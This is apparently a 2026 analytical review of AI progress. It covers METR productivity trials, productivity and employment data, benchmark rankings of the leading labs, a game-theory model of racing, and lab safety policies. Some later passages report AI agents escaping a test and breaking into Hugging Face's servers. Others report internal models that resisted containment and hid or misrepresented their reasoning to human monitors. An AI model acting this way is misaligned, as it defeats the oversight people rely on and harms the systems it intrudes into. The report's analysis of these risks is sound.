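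The finding that no model passed any task also depends on which tasks Epoch AI included. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

The results fall well short of the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Redwood Research notes Anthropic expected by early 2027. But they are not necessarily worse than other forecasters expected. When Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, first tried to automate his own job, AI failed at every task, and he predicted only that this would change by the end of the decade.

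### Do programmers work faster with AI?

METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they already knew. The programmers described each task in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI.

This is probably the clearest case of AI falling short of a forecast. METR's original paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), reports that economists had predicted AI would cut the time taken by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%. The programmers expected it to save them 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had saved them 20%.

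The trial covered a narrow group. People who know a large project well have less to gain from AI than newcomers do, and the tools of early 2025 are now very old. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
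| Original programmers, second experiment | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, second experiment | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR considered the data from its second experiment too compromised to prove an 18% productivity gain, although some people have presented it as proof. Both of the new intervals include zero, and the sample was biased because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

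A small number of missing tasks could matter a great deal. Suppose AI saves 4% on the tasks that programmers submit, but they hold back a tenth of their work, on which AI would save 90%:

time with AI = 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.87

The real saving would then be 13%, about three times the measured one. An outside analysis supports a bias in this direction. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. But 12% is still modest, so the missing tasks would have to be quite different from the submitted ones to bring the average near 40%.

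METR also couldn't reliably measure how much time programmers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited. It thinks AI was probably helping more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Nobody has repeated the trial cleanly with the models of late 2026, so we don't know whether the experts' forecasts were wrong or just early.

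### Productivity and jobs

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so a year of rapid AI progress has not visibly raised productivity growth.

The economy as a whole grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3%. Axios (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the government's upward revision to consumer spending and to investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside it is useful, so this growth is weak evidence of what AI does for the companies that use it.

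Economists' forecasts for productivity differ widely. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) predicted that AI would add no more than 0.66% to total factor productivity over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too little to notice in the quarterly figures. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Briggs and Kodnani, 2023), a Goldman Sachs paper, estimated that AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour in the decade after most companies had adopted it, a period that has hardly begun. Growth of 2.1% therefore does not fall short of either forecast. Todd and most of the other forecasters on his scorecard also expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

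The evidence on whether AI is reducing employment is mixed, even for young workers, whose tasks it might take over first. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not clearly fallen, according to *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026).

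The Canadian result suggests that something besides AI is hurting young workers. The decline in France is also hard to explain by AI alone, because it is measured from late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and could do little office work reliably. Higher interest rates are another possible cause.

The best-known warning about job losses came from Dario Amodei, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Losses on that scale have not happened, but the five-year period he gave runs until 2030.

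### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that there will be a long delay between AI gaining a capability and that capability changing the economy. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control and will adopt gradually, rather than something like a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

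Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, application and diffusion, which move at different speeds. Researchers can improve a model's capability in months. Turning it into a useful application takes longer, because the product has to be reliable. Self-driving cars took many years to go from impressive demonstrations to a commercial service, since developers had to collect experience on real roads without putting people in danger. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a widely used tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases.

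Diffusion through the economy is usually slowest, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades for similar reasons. They also warn against judging AI's spread by the number of users. One survey they cite found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

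The results in mathematics don't refute this argument, because they concern capability. The weak productivity figures don't confirm it either, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy from 2028 onwards would also expect little change in 2026.

Businesses may be slow to use AI because it isn't good enough yet. Dwarkesh (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues that large companies would use language models more if it were easier to get humanlike work out of them. He blames the models' lack of certain abilities, especially learning on the job, rather than cautious managers. If he is right, the delay could end quickly once models gain those abilities.

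Epoch AI's experience fits this explanation. Its staff are keen to use AI, and they started automating basic charts once a model could make them reliably. They didn't hand over the other tasks because the models' work wasn't good enough. But Epoch AI is a small research group that can change its methods quickly. A hospital would also have to consider regulators, insurers and patients' safety, so both explanations could be right in different places.

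Revenue is another reason to doubt that diffusion must be slow. Dwarkesh has also said that models become more *impressive* as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more *useful* only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI considers 2025 revenue a possible counterexample, and revenue grew faster than most people expected in 2026 as well. Generative AI also assisted with more work in 2025 than LEAP's forecasters predicted.

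AI revenue can beat forecasts without having much effect on productivity. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in July 2026 was $100 billion, about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, and many of their customers are abroad. Even if every customer were American and gained $3 for each dollar spent, the total benefit would be only about 1% of US GDP.

Research inside the labs may be the most important exception to slow diffusion. A lab can use a new model as soon as it is ready, without selling it or waiting for other organisations to change. In support of this, Kwa estimates that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by spring 2026, although some colleagues at METR disagree with the estimate.

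But a lab also needs new ideas, and AI is much worse at those. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and labs can already benefit from AI that only helps with code and experiments. If AI learns to do the rest of the research, capability could rise very quickly inside a few companies while hospitals, schools and most offices continue to change at the pace Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

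## How close is the race among the labs?

The leading American labs are very close. In November 2026 the three best public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they scored within four points of each other on a widely used index. First place had changed twice in two weeks. The best Chinese model that anyone can download was about three months behind by one public measure, and probably further behind on tests whose questions are secret.

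### How long does a lead last?

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, launched the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into one score. The top two places since then have been:

| Date | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) |
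| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | Gemini 4 Carbon (60) |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | GPT-6.2 Astra (about 62) |

Opus 5.5 led the new index for only a day because the index was only a day old when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead. Google's lead lasted about 12 days and was hardly meaningful. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon one point ahead of Opus 5.5 while Google was still offering Carbon only to selected users. By the time Artificial Analysis published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both models' scores had risen by a point, although neither model was new.

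Claude Fable 5.2 has a clearer lead with its score of 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It was still first among proprietary models on a related index on 3 December.

The leading model has often held its position only briefly. Claude Opus 4.6 took first place in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, but lost it the same month to Gemini 3.1 Pro, as *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports. Epoch AI finds that the longest lead on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was GPT-4's, which lasted about a year from March 2023. The next longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

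Rankings also depend heavily on release dates. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best model was tenth on the Artificial Analysis index in early September. Eight weeks later Google was first. That jump exaggerates how much Google's position changed, because the company had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

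### More releases, often in smaller steps

Anthropic released new models on three dates in 2024 and six in 2025. Epoch AI's data show five more by 9 June 2026. Google released models even faster in the autumn. Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon replaced Argon, then seven weeks old, in the Gemini app. Artificial Analysis reported in September that OpenAI had replaced GPT-6 Sol with a stronger version after a week.

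More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a lab can divide the same improvement into more versions. GPT-5.4 came 12 weeks after GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 seven weeks after that. Each gained about 2.4 ECI points, or 4.9 points in 19 weeks:

4.9 × 52 / 19 = 13 points a year

That is close to the top score's rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. Google's gains varied more between releases. Carbon came out four weeks after Argon and scored nine points higher. Neon followed three weeks later and added just one point, but it was mainly an improvement in price and speed.

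### Money and staff

Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware (2026) gives for 2025. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. These companies also supply much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so the spending supports those labs as well as their own.

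OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was $100 billion in July. If the $740 billion of buildings and equipment lasted six years on average, they would cost about $123 billion per year of use, before electricity, wages or interest. Other customers will cover part of that cost, but AI revenue has to keep growing quickly for the investment to pay off.

Much of the money is borrowed. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than their businesses generate. Companies that borrow to build must repay their lenders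 even if demand disappoints.

Anthropic has grown fastest. Todd calculated that its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. He doubted that this could last, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many customers. The price of renting AI chips, which usually falls by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. In November Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which would give it another source of money and many shareholders who expect growth.

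The labs also compete for researchers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Sam Altman said the same month that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, which is probably one reason no lab stays ahead for long.

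### How far behind are the Chinese labs?

Most comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open model's score. Epoch AI calculates open models' average lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares time horizons, and *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares scores on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

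| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| METR time horizons, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, matching what Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, while the leader, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. It measures how long ago a proprietary model reached the same score, not how long Moonshot will need to reach 368.

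Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag, up from an earlier estimate of three, may still be too low. The average gap on its index was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. In its data, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, two of the best open models of early 2026, came out five and seven months after Gemini 3 Pro and still scored lower. But each score is uncertain by several points, which can easily change the estimated lag by months.

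Mozilla found that the best closed models' time horizons were 1.74 times as long as the best open ones', and that closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months:

lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

METR's graph shows a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 to 2026. At that rate, the same ratio would mean a lag of only 2.8 months, so the open models' estimated lag depends partly on how fast the leading models are assumed to improve.

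Whether a test is public or private matters more than any of this. Developers can train on published questions or similar ones, and a lab trying to catch up has a strong reason to do so. When Artificial Analysis moved to an index based mostly on private questions or hidden answers, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. The company also changed the tests' subjects at the same time, so secrecy may not explain all of the increase. Kimi K3.1 Pro even had the highest score on one of the nine tests, which involves completing tasks by typing commands into a computer.

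Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones, because some are American, such as Amazon's Ergo, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and said it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). If that is true, the Chinese labs are closer than the table suggests. But an earlier closed model, Qwen3.7-Max, was about six months behind on the ECI when Alibaba released it in May, no better than the open models.

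The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, revising the limits several times. Chinese labs seem to train with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train its April 2026 model, V4 Pro, about 15% of Epoch's more speculative estimate for GPT-5. The two models have almost the same ECI score, but V4 Pro came eight and a half months later. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a lab could match GPT-5 after that delay with 28% of the original compute, so better methods would explain much of the saving. Chip controls can therefore keep a follower behind without stopping it from reaching each level a few months later. They may matter more if progress comes to depend on running millions of AI researchers at once, because that takes chips as well as good methods.

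### What public rankings leave out

Labs often have better models than the ones they sell, as Anthropic's results for its unreleased models show. Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score privately before releasing the model he counts.

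OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about two months before it sold a model of the same class to everyone. Adding this delay of two to four months to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag puts it five to seven months behind the best American models, including unreleased ones. Moonshot may also have a better private model, but Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, only eight days before anyone could download it.

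Rankings are even less reliable for ordering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The top three public models are four points apart, and one unreleased model could easily reverse the companies' order, so outsiders don't know which company has the best model.

A model's score also depends on how much computing power it uses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is far larger than any gap between the top labs. Fable 5.2, which had the lead, took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task at its highest setting. That was twice the cost of Fable 5.1, even though Anthropic had cut the price per unit of text. GPT-6.2 Sol scored only eight points lower than Fable 5.2, for about 94 cents per task.

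Few customers will pay 28 times as much for eight points, but a lab might for its own research. dprkay estimated $7,500 a day for the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers, enough for more than 280 tasks at Fable 5.2's price. So the AI a lab uses for research can be much stronger than what most customers use, even if the model is the same.

### Is "race" the right word?

In many ways the race looks like an ordinary market. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) that a customer sends to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that the model produces, less than it charged for Fable 5.1. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20% below its predecessor's. Google launched Argon and Carbon at half price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results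 on demanding work at lower cost.

The race has no finish line, and more than one company can succeed. A company that is three months behind can still make a great deal of money. Mowshowitz thinks that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5, so many customers have little reason to choose the leading model. GitHub now sells a programming tool that divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, argues that closed models keep their customers by becoming able to do new and more valuable tasks, while open models make the older tasks cheap. Both kinds of model can do well under those conditions.

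But automating AI research could change the race, and Anthropic and OpenAI openly aim to do it, as Todd points out. OpenAI's system card rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In OpenAI's 2025 policy, "High" meant roughly as much help as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

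If AI research feeds on itself, a lead of a few weeks could become much more valuable. Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart, and each doubling of capability takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The first takes 12 months:

lead during the first doubling = 2^(3/12) = 1.19

After five doublings, the next one takes 2.8 months, so a lab with a three-month lead is more than twice as capable as its competitor. The same three-month lead put it only 19% ahead when a doubling took 12 months, and the gap would have stayed at 19% if doublings had not sped up.

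Nobody has shown that progress will compound in this way, and so far the labs have caught up with each other quickly. OpenAI introduced reasoning models first, yet Anthropic had the top public model two years later. But that happened mostly before AI did much of the research, so it's only moderate evidence that labs will keep catching up. "Race" is a fair word for the attempt to automate research, where both companies have reason to think that arriving first could matter, but it's slightly misleading for the competition over customers.

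A decisive lead might also be hard to see from outside. Axios reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A lab that did so could fall in the public rankings while it pulled ahead.

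## Does competition make the labs less careful?

Competition has weakened the labs' promises about safety. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and partly blamed competition. OpenAI's policy lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. There is weaker evidence that competition has made the labs act less carefully, because in 2026 both companies delayed or restricted models that they could have sold sooner.

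### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use game theory to show how a race can push teams into taking risks. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's payoff is:

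- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

Here e is the enmity between teams, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A chooses safety s, B can win only with a safety level below s − 0.3. B's choice is then between:

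winning: s − 0.3

letting A win: (1 − 0.5) × s = 0.5s

B prefers to let A win only if A's safety level, s, is 0.6 or less. If A chose 0.8, B could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth almost 0.5 to B, while losing would be worth 0.4. So A chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. Without B, A could have chosen total safety.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If B's capability were 0.8, the gap would be 0.1, A's safety would fall to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

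Teams reason differently when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

The overall chance of disaster is the average over all possible capabilities. The table uses μ = 1, so a lab can make up for any lack of capability by dropping all precautions.

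| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams increases the danger here, and having more teams usually does too. But extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Surprisingly, ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know how far ahead or behind it is can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race.

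The danger also depends on how much a team gains by skimping on safety. If capabilities ranged up to 4 instead of 1, the risk with two hostile, fully informed teams would fall from 67% to 23%.

### How well does the model fit the labs?

The leading labs are close together, and in the model a small gap makes the winner reckless. They can also estimate their rivals' progress from public tests. Enmity is harder to measure, but Lawfare notes that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. A lab that expects a rival's AI to be dangerous has much the same reason to skip precautions as one that hates its rival.

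Other assumptions in the model fit AI development poorly. It assumes one race with one winner, which describes the attempt to automate AI research better than the chatbot market, where the second-place company can also make money. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a lab in fifth place could release an AI system that helps someone build a weapon.

In the model, precautions are also purely a disadvantage until the race ends. In practice, customers want reliable AI systems, and a lab that causes an accident can lose business long before anyone builds AGI. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many rounds in which careless developers move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their own gains. This risk gives even a selfish developer some reason to be careful.

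The result about information may not hold in a longer race either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In a single race, a team that knows the gap between itself and its rivals can tell how much safety it must give up to win, but over many rounds the same knowledge can reassure it that a rival is not secretly pulling ahead.

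In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simple race game and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. AI labs differ greatly from players in a game because they have lawyers, regulators and reputations, but the result is a reason to look for carelessness among the labs that are trying to catch up as well as among the leaders.

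### What the labs' policies allow

Each leading lab has a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

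The public admission is a useful condition because it should let outsiders see when OpenAI uses the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Once a dangerous model is on sale without safeguards, a second one may add little to the total risk, so the least careful lab could lower the standard for the others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also gives the final say to the company's executives, who can approve or reject the recommendations of its safety advisers, under the oversight of a board committee.

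Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, applied regardless of what rivals did. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. The company removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

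The current version, from July, still contains some commitments to delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
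| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" refers to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, a threshold Anthropic said in November it might soon meet. The table has no row for a close rival with poor safeguards, which is the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Three labs are almost level and their best models are secret, so Anthropic is unlikely to have the evidence that either of the first two rows requires. Anthropic also says in the policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but that leaves the decision to the company.

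Competition may not be the whole explanation for the rewrite. Anthropic told Business Insider that it reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. But Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake in the first place, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy also describes fixed lists of safeguards as too rigid. A company that found its promise inconvenient might also prefer to blame its competitors. Still, rigidity explains only why Anthropic dropped the lists, because it could have kept an unconditional promise to pause and used more flexible tests to decide when the promise applied.

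After Anthropic turned down the US Defense Department's terms on safety grounds, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was willing to lose the business, but the department still had a supplier.

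### The departures and dismissals of autumn 2026

Fortune reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the company and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Another researcher said publicly that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to a second Fortune article.

Anthropic's leaders dispute the charge that they are reckless more than they dispute the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that the company's strategy is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. But the company's alignment lead had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

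David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

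Robinson mainly blamed OpenAI's culture for the rush between launches, though the rush sounds like an effect of competition. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that he said "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). A company could believe in learning by trial and error even if it had no rivals.

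Two days before Robinson's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

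OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

The researchers' accounts are more specific. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, but that the company had given her access for recruiting and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.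 In a joint letter, the researchers denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak up.

Nobody outside OpenAI has seen enough evidence to decide between these accounts. Even if the researchers are right, OpenAI may have been trying to protect its reputation after an embarrassing incident, and a company without competitors might do the same. The dismissals are weak evidence about the effects of the race, though they could make OpenAI less safe if staff stop raising problems.

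In late November Axios published the broadest account of staff concerns, based on more than two dozen sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some staff think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

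OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own detriment. The sources are anonymous, and "many" could be a small share of each company's staff. The report also shows the companies holding back their strongest models, which one would not expect in a simple race to the bottom.

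### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make labs more careful. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Amodei says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few such messages. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and rivals can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes. He concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real", that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that this company's lead also speeds up the field.

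Amodei describes this mechanism from experience, without figures or named examples. The spread of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, looks like an example of it. Amodei committed Anthropic to them early in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had such access, and that the company could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto the reports. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

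The order of events is consistent with imitation, but both companies had other reasons to act. Their models had broken into outside systems that summer, and the White House was encouraging similar steps across the industry. OpenAI had also made its commitment before the October dismissals, when the three researchers urged it to honor it. The company kept its word within about six weeks, so their fear that it would abandon outside evaluation has not come true.

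The labs have also given up sales. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, so concern about its cyber capabilities was reasonable. Two months later Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction probably cost Anthropic less revenue than it seems, because the company was already short of computing power to serve its customers.

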